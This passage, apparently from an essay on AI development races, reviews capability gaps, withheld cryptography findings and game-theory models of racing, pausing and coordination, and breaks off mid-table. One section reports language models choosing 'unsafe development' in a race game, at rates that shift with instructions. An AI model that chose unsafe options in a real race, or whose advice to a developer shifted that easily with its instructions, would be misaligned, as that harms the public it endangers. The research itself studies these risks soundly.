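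Kimi K3 also shows how much the size of the American lead depends on the ability in question. In May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber abilities. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 ten weeks later. *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (Axios, 2026) took K3's scores on key benchmarks as a sign of how quickly an American lead can shrink. K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026).

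The British and American institutes then tested K3's cyber abilities. K3 did not gain full control of the target in any of 41 tests based on flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, while the best models did so in an average of 20 (CAISI, 2026). K3 completed an attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models. Amodei's estimate therefore looks better than it did from the headline scores. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the weakness.

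All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test, and a leader may have a better one in-house. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. Cloutier and colleagues assume that Anthropic's Mythos finished training in mid-February 2026, 114 days before the release of Fable. If a follower releases its models as soon as they are ready, the measured lead is shorter than the real one by the length of the leader's delay.

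### The withheld cryptography findings

AI companies have tried to keep a discovery that came from unreleased models from spreading. Anthropic had published some of its earlier findings in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes attacks on a proposed digital signature scheme and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

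The later findings were more serious. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement on 5 December 2026 that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies described no immediate threat to the public. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery was new and valid.

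VandeHei adds that Google had made similar progress, though less of it. In this account, none of the companies had broken encryption, but they thought they plausibly could with enough compute. The Trump administration asked them to pause the work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. Other reports attributed the request to the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government. According to Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, the agency has disputed those reports. The companies' joint statement does not mention a pause.

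Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer at MIT and winner of the Turing Award, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. In Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, the argument is that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a handful of laboratories. Slowing legitimate research would leave adversaries free to make similar ones. (Goldwasser also co-founded a company that sells encryption products.)

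The separate discoveries at Anthropic and OpenAI support this argument up to a point. They show that a second laboratory at the frontier could find the weaknesses, but not how soon a laboratory with less compute could. The companies could hardly urge everyone to change their encryption without revealing that weaknesses existed, and they said in their statement that these were in the underlying mathematics, so rivals now know that a search is worth funding.

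Even a short delay in the spread of the methods may be useful here, because defenders can finish replacing the vulnerable encryption. The replacement already exists, and both companies plan to move their own systems to it in the first half of 2027. A few months' delay could allow a system to change over before an attacker can exploit the weakness. This is a good reason to withhold the methods but a weaker reason to pause research, since a pause would also leave defenders knowing less about which systems to replace.

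### Whether rising costs concentrate the frontier

All three companies in that episode are American and very rich, which fits the view that the frontier is becoming more exclusive. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined. Most of an AI company's compute goes to experiments rather than to training the final model, so a follower that copies only the final recipe saves less than it might hope. The leaders can copy too, especially from open models. Some innovations also save more compute in larger training runs, which favours companies that can afford those runs.

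For these reasons, Epoch AI doubts that companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute can fully make up the difference. It expects the gap between American and Chinese developers not to narrow much over the next two or three years, partly because of export controls on chips. Leaders may also extend their lead by using their best models to speed up their own research. Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief executive, has said the gap may be widening. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that Chinese open-weight laboratories will be the first to run short of funds.

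However, some evidence suggests that the ability to build advanced AI could spread more widely. In November 2025 CAISI noted that a growing number of Chinese companies were building models at China's frontier. Chatham House argues that defence spending, and governments' wish not to depend on foreign AI, could help other countries build competitive industries. But it accepts that money and infrastructure remain among the main barriers, and much of the growth it foresees is in applying AI rather than building the most advanced models.

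The cost of building the most advanced model can rise while the cost of matching an existing one falls. Suppose this year's most advanced model costs $1 billion to build. If next year's costs $3 billion, and matching this year's then costs only $330 million, fewer developers will be able to afford the most advanced model, but more will be able to afford one as capable as this year's. A pact among the few rich developers in the lead could therefore delay the first appearance of a new capability, but only until the next group could build it without them.

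## Why developers keep going, and what more competitors change

The estimates of delay so far have taken each developer's speed as given. But developers consider their rivals when they choose how fast to work, so gaining or losing a competitor can change how all the others behave.

### Patent races

Economists first studied this with patent races, in which the first firm to succeed takes the whole prize. In *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), Glenn Loury assumed that each firm pays for all its research at the start, and that spending more raises its hazard rate of success. An extra rival makes each firm less likely to win, so each invests less. The invention still arrives sooner, because the newcomer adds more to the total hazard rate than the other firms' cuts subtract.

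In 1980, Tom Lee and Louis Wilde published a reformulation of the model that changed one assumption. Their firms pay as they go and stop paying when one of them wins. An extra rival makes the race likely to end earlier, so a firm that speeds up expects to pay the higher cost for less time. In their version, each firm works harder when it has more rivals, and the invention arrives even sooner.

The table shows an example of both models with a discount rate of 5 percent a year and a cost that rises with the square of the hazard rate. The costs are set so that two firms behave the same way in both models.

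| Firms | Each firm's hazard rate, paying at the start | Average wait | Each firm's hazard rate, paying as they go | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35% a year | 17 months | 35% a year | 17 months |
| 4 | 30% a year | 10.1 months | 43% a year | 7.0 months |
| 5 | 28% a year | 8.7 months | 45% a year | 5.4 months |

These responses change the delay caused by a developer dropping out. If one of five firms that pay at the start drops out, the delay would be 2.2 months if the other four kept their effort the same. Because they invest more when they expect fewer rivals, it is 1.4 months. When firms pay as they go, the other four reduce their effort slightly, which raises the delay from 1.3 months to 1.6. AI companies pay in both ways, since they commit to data centres years ahead but pay researchers by the month.

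In both models, firms spend more than is best for them as a group, because part of what each gains by speeding up comes from reducing its rivals' chances. But neither model includes any danger worse than a firm losing its money.

### Cutting corners to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which developers can trade safety for a better chance of winning. Each of *n* teams has a capability, *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first powerful AI. That team's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards rivals. If *e* is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is high,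 capability affects who wins much more than reducing safety does.

Suppose that no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it, so it gains ε*se*/μ. Against that, it had a chance of 1/*n* of winning anyway, and that victory is now more likely to end in disaster, which costs it ε/*n*. The gain and the cost balance at

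*s* = μ/(*en*),

or at full safety if that comes to more than 1. Extra teams reduce safety because a team that will probably lose has little reason to make its own victory safe.

The teams may also know only their own capabilities, or everyone's. Armstrong and colleagues derived a formula for each case, and the table uses these formulas with enmity at its maximum of 1.

| Chance of disaster | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's |
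|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, μ = 10 | 0% | 1.3% | 10% |
| Five teams, μ = 10 | 0% | 0.5% | 22% |

Going from two teams to five usually makes things worse, but not when ability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own ability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are five teams.

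Information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous in this model because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. Teams without that information can respond only to the average situation. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to having no such information, since nobody knew how hard the task would be. Developers today can read one another's test scores, so the right-hand column is probably more accurate now.

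The finding about information does not hold in every model of this kind. In Emery-Xu's model, from *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, rivals can also learn from public information that they are far apart in capability, and then they compete less. Public information is safer in this model unless a small advantage is enough to decide the race.

Reducing enmity makes the race safer in all three of Armstrong and colleagues' cases. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) study one way to reduce it, in which developers promise in advance that the winner will give part of any enormous profits to good causes. Suppose the winner gives away half, and every team considers money going to those causes 40 percent as bad as a disaster. Effective enmity falls from 1 to 0.625. When μ is 2 and everyone's capability is known, this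 lowers the chance of disaster from 42 to 28 percent with two teams, and from 67 to 52 percent with five. For this to work, the developers have to believe that the winner would keep the promise even when rich and powerful enough to break it.

### Racing for a prize not worth having

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, safety reduces a team's lead but uses none of its money or staff. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed raises a firm's chance of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, while putting more into safety lowers the chance that AGI brings catastrophe but delays its arrival.

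If regulators split an industry's fixed pool of researchers and chips among more firms, each firm devotes a larger share of its resources to speed, so the industry moves faster and less safely. A merger would have the opposite effect. A newcomer with its own money and chips, by contrast, makes the pool larger as well as more divided.

As the number of firms grows and safety gets a smaller share, the expected value of AGI to the firm that builds it falls, reaching zero at a critical number of firms. Above that number the expected value is negative, but firms keep racing "because other firms are racing," as Dziuda explained in an article from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026). A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win.

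In a made-up example, two firms can build AGI. Whichever builds it first has a 60 percent chance of gaining 10 and a 40 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in which each firm loses 20. A firm that builds AGI alone expects 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, so it would rather nobody built it. But if its rival is going ahead, the firm expects −8 if it stays out and −5 if it joins the race with an even chance of winning, so it joins.

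The example is a stag hunt, because each firm would stop if it expected the other to stop. If the chance of catastrophe were 25 percent, building AGI alone would be worth 2.5 and the same firms would be in a prisoner's dilemma. A race that has become bad even for its winner may therefore be easier to end by agreement than one that is still worth winning. (The example leaves out the extra risk that a second firm adds by making both hurry. If that were large enough, staying out would be better.)

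In *The Suicide Region*, Tan applies similar reasoning to the United States and China, which are speeding up investment while acknowledging that AGI could cause a global catastrophe. If a catastrophe would hurt a country equally whoever caused it, the harm cancels out when the country compares racing with waiting, leaving only the advantage of being first.

In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on safety depends on the number of firms. With few firms, extra resources can make the race safer because firms also have more to spend on safety. Above the critical number of firms, extra resources make the race more dangerous. A limit on chips could therefore reduce the risk when there are many firms and increase it when there are few.

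In this model, if a firm can convincingly commit to moving slowly, its rivals slow down too. One developer's restraint would then slow the technology by more than that developer's own lost progress. How much more depends on how strongly the rivals respond, which the next model quantifies.

### How much delay a racing developer will accept

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) studies a *takeoff period* that begins when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when it surpasses human experts in every field. In its model, each developer divides its compute among customers, safety research and research on making AI more capable. The developer chooses the share for capability research and keeps to it. A catastrophe caused by any developer destroys what all of them stand to gain.

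The *cumulative hazard*, *H*, is the sum of the monthly hazard rates of a catastrophe over a period. The chance of a catastrophe during that period is 1 − *e*^(−*H*), where *e* here is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. For example, twelve months at 1 percent each give an *H* of 0.12 and an 11 percent chance of catastrophe.

Slowing down gives safety researchers more time to learn before AI reaches each new level, but it also exposes the world to the dangers of each level for longer. Gan calls the net reduction in cumulative hazard from another month of delay the *value of a month*, so a value of 1 percent means a reduction of 0.01. Delay would add to the danger if safety researchers learned nothing from the extra time.

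A racing developer accepts another month of delay only if the value of a month is at least

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value with three developers |
|---|---|---|
| *N* | Number of developers | 3 |
| *r* | Loss in value when a payoff arrives a month later | 0.25% |
| κ | Sensitivity of the contest: a month's head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by *e*^κ | 0.075 |
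| π | Share of the industry's final value that goes to the winner as a prize | 0.5 |

Suppose three developers are equally far along. Each will end up with a business worth 1, and one of them will also win a prize worth 3, so each expects a total of 2. A month's head start raises a developer's chance of winning by about 1.7 percentage points, which is worth 0.05, or 2.5 percent of its expected total. Getting everything a month earlier is worth another 0.25 percent. A month of delay therefore reduces the value a developer expects by 2.75 percent.

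The developer reduces only the hazard from its own work by slowing down, and that is a third of the total. A month must therefore be worth three times 2.75 percent, or 8.25 percent, before the developer will wait. The formula gives the same answer: 3 × 0.25 + 7.5 × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25.

A *common rule* is one limit on speed that binds every developer. When they all wait together, nobody's chance of winning changes and the whole hazard falls. They lose only 0.25 percent for each month's delay, because payoffs arrive later. A common rule that served the developers' joint interests would keep slowing them until the value of a month's delay fell to 0.25 percent, one thirty-third of the level at which a racing developer stops slowing.

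The next table shows what happens when Gan changes the number of developers but keeps the value of the prize and each developer's compute the same.

| | Value of a month needed for delay | Compute spent on capability | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing developers | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three racing developers | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
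| Four racing developers | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three, with a prize that ignores speed | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The four developers would spend even more on capability research if they could, but the model reserves 5 percent of compute for safety. Under the common rule, research almost stops. The period still ends after 69 months because compute doubles every six months, so even a tiny share eventually becomes a large amount. For the same reason, halving the research share from 50 to 25 percent adds only about four months. The best rule that delays the end of the period by no more than a year would leave a 47 percent chance of catastrophe.

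### What Gan assumes and what follows

Gan assumed the speed of the race. He took the 18 months and the 75 percent chance of catastrophe from an example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. He also assumed that three racing developers would spend half their compute on capability research, and chose κ to match. The model therefore cannot show that real developers will race this fast. It shows that if they do, and the danger is this great, impatience and shared risk are not enough to explain their haste, and competition for the prize must explain most of it.

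Removing the contest would close 91 percent of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule. If Gan first made each developer count all of the hazard from its own work, removing the contest would account for 39 percent of the gap. The average is 65 percent. The contest explains less of the gap if AI is less dangerous. With a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, the average falls to 44 percent. Below about 12 percent, impatience and shared risk alone would push developers past the assumed speed, leaving nothing for the contest to explain. Surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites have medians of 5 to 10 percent, although those figures do not assume a fast takeoff.

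The effect of extra competitors also depends on whether the danger is fixed for the whole industry or for each developer. In the table, the industry's total danger at a given speed is the same however many developers it contains, so each one's share shrinks as others join. If each developer instead adds a fixed hazard of its own, the value a month must have for developers to delay is about 7.5 percent with two developers, 8.3 with three, 8.0 with four and 7.5 with five. More competitors need not make each developer race harder, because each has a smaller chance of the prize. In Gan's calculations for one to five developers, the total risk still rises because more of them are running dangerous projects.

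The common rule in Gan's model serves only the developers. The model leaves out the benefits of faster progress to customers and the losses a catastrophe would inflict on everyone else, so the best speed for society could be higher or lower.

### One developer's restraint, or everyone's findings

Gan then considers what happens if only one of the three developers slows to the pace of the common rule. The other two reduce their research only from 50 to 35 percent of compute and, by the model's formula for arrival dates, finish after about 20 months instead of 18. The frontier is therefore delayed by about two months, compared with 51 months if all three slow down.

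The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, more than such a short delay would suggest, mostly because the restrained developer no longer adds its third of the hazard. This drop is still only 27 percent of the reduction under the common rule. The share is similar for milder restraint. A developer that cuts its research to 10 percent of compute achieves 30 percent of what the same cut would achieve if it applied to every developer.

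When one developer slows down slightly, its rivals' response also depends on the prize. They slow down too if the prize is large relative to the businesses they will own anyway, and speed up if it is small. With three developers, the response changes direction when the prize is worth three times one of those businesses, which is exactly the value Gan chose. So there is no general reason to expect restraint to spread, although it does in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model.

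Requiring more safety work does not stop the race either. If every developer had to spend 25 percent of its compute on safety instead of 5 percent, racing developers would raise their research share to 75 percent, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54 percent. Under a common rule with the same safety spending, the chance would be 4 percent. Gan uses this result to argue that the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on audits that AI companies signed in September 2026, can reduce the risk but will not slow development.

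In the model, developers would slow to the pace of the common rule if they all immediately published every finding about capabilities. No developer could win a prize by moving faster, because none could get ahead. Each developer's research would also advance everyone's AI, so the developer would have to weigh the whole danger against a gain it shared with its rivals.

This would require more openness than any developer now practises. Delaying publication gives the publisher a head start, and keeping research private gives developers a reason to hurry again. Gan also notes that foreign rivals could read the findings. The number of developers is fixed in the model, but in reality publication would help new ones reach the frontier, as it helped the two graduates who rebuilt GPT-2. A newcomer that read everything and published nothing would have an advantage over all the others.

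### Experiments with people

People may not behave as these models predict. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online, and 340 completed the experiment. Participants played in pairs, each as a company in a technological race. In every round, both players chose safe or unsafe development without knowing the other's choice. Safe development moved a company forward one step, and unsafe development moved it one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

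Unsafe development also paid better in every round, whatever the rival did. Two safe players earned 1 unit each, and two unsafe players earned 2 each. If only one was unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. The player in front at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split them. But a winner who had chosen unsafe development could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the proportion of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

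The game comes from *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), which models players who tend to copy whoever does well. When the final prize is close and unsafe development is *s* times as fast, players as a group do better by being safe if the risk of a setback exceeds 1 − 1/*s*. But they settle on safe development only if the risk exceeds 1 − 1/(3*s*). At the speed used in the experiment, those thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. When the risk is between these thresholds, players end up developing unsafely although all would gain from being safe. Below 33 percent, the players are better off developing unsafely.

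The people in the experiment responded much less to the risk. They made unsafe choices 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. At 90 percent, two players who were always unsafe would have earned about 7 units each on average, compared with 59 for two who were always safe. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be safer at 90 percent than at 60, and that their general willingness to gamble would affect their choices, but the data supported neither prediction.

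The rival's behaviour mattered more. The odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had been unsafe in the previous round. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and it cannot establish that one choice caused the next, but the association was strong in every version they tried.

The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is less certain. When both players had just been safe, the one behind was more likely to turn unsafe, but this result was statistically significant in only one of the two full analyses. When a player had just been unsafe and the rival safe, the opposite pattern appeared, and the player was more likely to stay unsafe if ahead.

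The experiment is better evidence about how people react to a rival than about how much competition adds to danger. Everyone had exactly one rival, so no group faced zero rivals or more than one. The setback hurt only the player who suffered it, unlike the shared catastrophes in the models of Gan and Bueno de Mesquita.

### Language models playing the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the two-player game and compared them with the human participants. Over the first five rounds, the humans were unsafe 56 percent of the time on average. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano (17 percent), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 (22 percent) and Claude Opus 5 (33 percent) were unsafe much less often. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano was close to the human average at 54 percent, and Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent. Each model tended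 to stick to a narrow range of strategies, while the people used many.

Pham and colleagues also ran 180 races with three, four or five players, the only test here of the effect of adding competitors. They used two of the models, each playing against copies of itself.

| Unsafe choices | Three players | Four players | Five players |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% | 87% | 84% |

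Neither model became steadily less safe as the number of players grew. Changing the number also changed the payoffs and the length of the instructions, so the effect of competition alone is unclear.

It is also unclear how well language models understood the game. When Pham and colleagues tested one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a round would change the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. Other models may do better. But when the researchers told models to act as executives with more or less appetite for risk, the rate of unsafe choices changed by 50 to 98 percentage points. Because the choices depended so much on instructions, these results are weak evidence of what an AI company, or an AI system advising one, would do in a real race.

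### Waiting for a rival to go first

In all these races a developer gains something by moving sooner, but it may also gain by letting a rival take the first risk. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that have each built an AI system and must decide whether to release it now or later. An early release wins a larger share of the market and reveals whether the system is safe. A firm that waits can test its system privately, but the test may be wrong. The two systems may share flaws, so each firm can learn about its own system from what happens to its rival's.

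If private tests are perfect, firms learn nothing from an early release that they couldn't learn by waiting. Together they would do best to wait, but each may release early to take customers from the other. If the tests are poor and the systems have identical flaws, one or both firms may wait even though both would profit if both released early and learned about the flaws, because each prefers to let the other experiment.

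As the systems become more likely to be unsafe, the firms go from releasing too early, to releasing too little, to both waiting, which by then is best for the two of them together. A larger first-mover advantage or greater similarity between the systems makes a premature release more likely. Similarity has this effect because a firm whose own system is safe can expect its rival's to be safe too, and has more to gain by reaching customers first.

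Sometimes two firms could end up either waiting or releasing early. Each would wait if it expected the other to wait, but releases early because it expects the other to release early. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by the fear of missing out. Changing what the firms expect of each other could then be enough to stop an early release, even if the payoffs stay the same.

The model is about releasing a finished system, and a firm that waits for its rival's release can keep building its next one. Competition could therefore keep new AI from the public for a while without delaying frontier development.

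## When rivals can stop together

Some races would end if every rival were sure that the others would stop. *Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), quotes two AI company leaders who spoke at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, answered "I think so" to the question of whether he would call for a pause that all his competitors were sure to join. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said he would prefer that, but thought an agreement for both sides to slow down would be very hard to enforce.

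If both men meant what they said, they described a stag hunt, in which good evidence that the others have stopped is enough to make a company stop, without any penalty.

### How large the danger has to be

The same race can be either game, depending on how the shared danger compares with the private gain. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, shows where one turns into the other. Let winning be worth *W*, let a catastrophe cost everyone *D*, and let *q* be the chance that whoever builds the machine causes a catastrophe. If nobody builds it, both sides get 0. A developer that builds while its rival stops expects

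(1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*.

This is more than 0 only if *q* is below *W*/(*W* + *D*). Below that crossover, a developer would build even if its rival had stopped, which makes the race a prisoner's dilemma. Above it, the developer would rather stop too. (If the rival builds, the developer does better by building too, since the danger is there anyway.)

| A catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, times | Crossover |
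|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 33% |
| 9 | 10% |
| 19 | 5% |

The essay is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, who had argued that a pact could work only if the chance of doom were "well north of 50%". A country could answer a nuclear strike, he reasoned, but it could not answer a rival's superintelligence by building its own afterwards. However, the threshold is 50 percent only for someone who thinks human extinction is no worse than winning is good. The cost of losing to a rival is not in the formula, because a developer that is sure its rival has stopped cannot lose to it.

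Ash's worry also matters because the harm from losing affects how sure a developer must be of its rival before it dares to stop. In the next table, as in the essay, a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and each developer has an even chance of winning if both build.

| Chance of catastrophe | Confidence needed if losing is as bad as winning is good | Confidence needed if losing is three times as bad |
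|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% |
| 12% | 81% | 90% |
| 15% | 63% | 77% |
| 20% | 44% | 62% |
| 30% | 26% | 41% |

Just above the crossover, a stag hunt is hardly easier to escape than a prisoner's dilemma. To stop together, the two sides must also roughly agree on the danger. If one side estimates it at 5 percent and the other at 20 percent, the first is in a prisoner's dilemma and will build whatever the other does, and the second, knowing this, will build too.

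The essay notes that Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the danger at 10 percent or more, and concludes that the leaders of AI companies should be able to cooperate, given their own estimates. That depends largely on how much they value winning. One reader objected that an executive who expects superintelligence to prevent his own ageing and death may value it very highly. If he put the danger at 10 percent, he would prefer to stop alongside his rivals only if he thought a catastrophe would be more than nine times as bad as winning would be good.

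### Coordination without a treaty

The researcher Katja Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, had made a similar argument with different numbers. Building AI costs 1, and a side that builds alone takes 10 from the other. Any building at all also brings a chance of disaster, in which both sides lose 10. If that chance is 50 percent, the expected payoffs are:

| | B stops | B builds |
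|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 0, 0 | −10, −1 |
| **A builds** | −1, −10 | −6, −6 |

With these stakes, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when the chance of disaster is below 45 percent. Between 45 and 90 percent it is a stag hunt, in which each side wants to do whatever the other does. Above 90 percent, neither side would build even if the other did, because the small chance of avoiding a loss isn't worth the cost of building.

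Grace thinks people picture coordination too narrowly, as a worldwide treaty that every country is always tempted to break. The whole world coordinates on not eating sand, with no treaty, because almost nobody wants to eat it. If AI is bad enough for its own builder, spreading good information about it might be most of what is needed to stop people from building it. Stigma can also hold back something that many people would like to do. For instance, countries with different cultures have restricted human cloning, apparently without any explicit agreement. And if the United States would slow down were it not for China, then China could propose that both slow down and expect the United States to accept.

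Holding back may sometimes be the better choice even while a rival races. Grace built a simple model in which two sides divide their effort between speed and safety. In one version, unsafe AI has a 7 percent chance of causing doom, and the rival puts everything into speed. A side that puts everything into safety gives up its whole chance of winning, but half of its safety work benefits the rival. That side still does best by concentrating on safety, because getting the likely winner halfway to a safe design is worth more than an even chance of winning with an unsafe one. Grace admits that the model is flawed and uses it only to show that the case for racing isn't obvious.

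The comparison with sand is weaker because anyone can find out what sand is like without risking anyone else, and nobody disputes the result. Grace reports that the median machine learning researcher put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5 to 10 percent. On the first table's figures, someone who accepts that estimate is in a stag hunt only if they think extinction is at least 9 to 19 times as bad as winning is good. Many people think it is, but a government concerned only with the next war may not.

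Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a more serious objection in 2024, which the essay on the prisoner's dilemma quotes. He argued that by the time the American and Chinese governments take superintelligence seriously enough to fear it, they will also see that being a few months behind could leave them behind for good. Any pact would then be very unstable, because either side could break out of it quickly. His objection is compatible with the situation being a stag hunt. The essay concedes that verification and assurance are the hard part, and whether they can be good enough depends on how soon each side would learn what the other was doing.

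### When every stop is visible

*Racing to Ruin* models two firms that develop a technology at the same steady speed until each chooses to stop. A firm that stops can never restart. In the simplest version, each firm's profit grows at a rate α from its own progress and shrinks at a rate β from its rival's. Pushing the frontier forward risks a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. This risk rises as the technology advances and disappears once both firms have stopped.

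Suppose α is 50 percent a year, β is 25 percent a year, and the hazard rate starts at 5 percent a year and doubles every year. The hazard rate reaches 50 percent after 3.3 years. From then on, a firm whose rival has already stopped would want to stop as well, because the danger of going further outweighs the extra profit. Each firm knows this about the other, so if both are still working at 3.3 years, either can stop, confident that the other will see it and follow immediately. A firm that carried on would only face more danger and a stronger rival. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the frontier does not pass this point in any equilibrium.

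The argument applies to any number of firms. If five are still working, the first to stop knows that the other four will see it stop. The next knows that the remaining three will see it, and so on down to the last firm, which prefers to stop for its own sake. Having more developers therefore does not by itself prevent them from stopping, as long as each can see what the others do and all of them know that the last one would stop.

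However, even when the firms can see each other stop, they don't stop as early as they would like. In the example, both would be better off if they stopped together after 2.3 years, when the hazard reaches α − β, or 25 percent a year. But at that point, if one firm stopped, the other would carry on alone for another year. The firms are in a prisoner's dilemma until 3.3 years have passed. After that they are in a stag hunt, which they can solve by watching each other.

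### Slow news and low trust

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that news of a stop takes time to arrive. A firm that stops now falls behind while its rival works on unawares, and the rival's progress keeps the danger alive. If the news is slow enough, neither firm gains by stopping first, and racing until disaster strikes becomes an equilibrium. With a constant hazard rate λ that is already higher than α, and a discount rate *r*, this happens when the average delay is longer than

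(λ − α + β)/(*r*α).

In the worked example, λ is 1, α is 0.5, β is 0.25 and *r* is 0.1. If these are yearly rates, an endless race is possible only if the news takes more than 15 years on average, or more than six with a hazard rate of 0.55. When the news is faster, each firm would still rather stop second, so each may wait a while for the other to stop first. They will not wait long if the news is quick, since the second firm gains very little from its head start.

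Those long delays depend on each firm being certain that its rival is rational. Fudenberg and Koh relax this assumption by letting each firm suspect that its rival may be "crazy", meaning that it will never stop. The firms can then stop in two ways. They can agree on a date and each stop on it without waiting for the other, or one can stop first and hope that its rival is rational and follows.

Faster news that a firm has stopped helps the firm that stops first, because a rational rival follows sooner. But it also undermines an agreement to stop on a set date. Each firm is tempted to keep working until it confirms that the other has stopped, and waiting is less dangerous when confirmation comes quickly. If both wait, neither stops. The table shows the result in the worked example when each firm thinks there is about an 8 percent chance that its rival is rational.

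| Average time for the news to arrive | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|
| More than 2.3 years | Rational firms both stop at once, or nobody ever stops |
| Between 7 months and 2.3 years | Nobody ever stops |
| Less than 7 months | Stopping first can pay, and an endless race becomes less likely |

Shortening the monitoring delay from three years to one would therefore remove the only good outcome, which would return only if the delay were shortened further. This happens only when a firm thinks there is a 7 to 12 percent chance that its rival is rational. If the hazard rate is 0.6 instead of 1, the same formulas give a range of 34 to 42 percent, so firms need to trust each other more when the technology is less dangerous.

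Above the band, trust matters far more than the speed of news. When the news takes a month and the firms give each other an 8 percent chance of being rational, the chance that two rational firms never stop could be as high as 38 percent. If they give each other a 50 percent chance, it is at most 0.3 percent. Better monitoring is therefore unlikely to do harm between rivals who think each other reasonably likely to be rational, but it can't replace that belief. In this example, even instant news would not get them to stop if each thought there was less than about a 5 percent chance that the other would ever stop.

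Two assumptions make stopping easier here than it may be in practice. The first is that a stop is permanent, whereas a real laboratory could start again. The second is that the danger ends when the work does. If a technology stays dangerous after people stop improving it, stopping prevents only the danger that further progress would add. Firms that already face a severe risk then have less to lose by continuing.

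### Matching the speed of safety research

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a second paper by Fudenberg and Koh (September 2026), drops both assumptions. It lets two firms speed up, slow down or pause whenever they like. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction, *g*, of the firms' top speed. A disaster can happen only while the frontier is above the level that safety research has reached, but then it can happen at any time, even during a pause. *Pacing* means developing below top speed so that safety research can keep up.

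Suppose the hazard rate is the same everywhere above the safe level, and the firms all start at that level. Whether they pace or race then depends on two thresholds. The last column of the table gives an example in which α is 30 percent a year, β is 20 percent and safety research advances at half of top speed.

| Hazard rate above the safe level | Equilibrium | Example |
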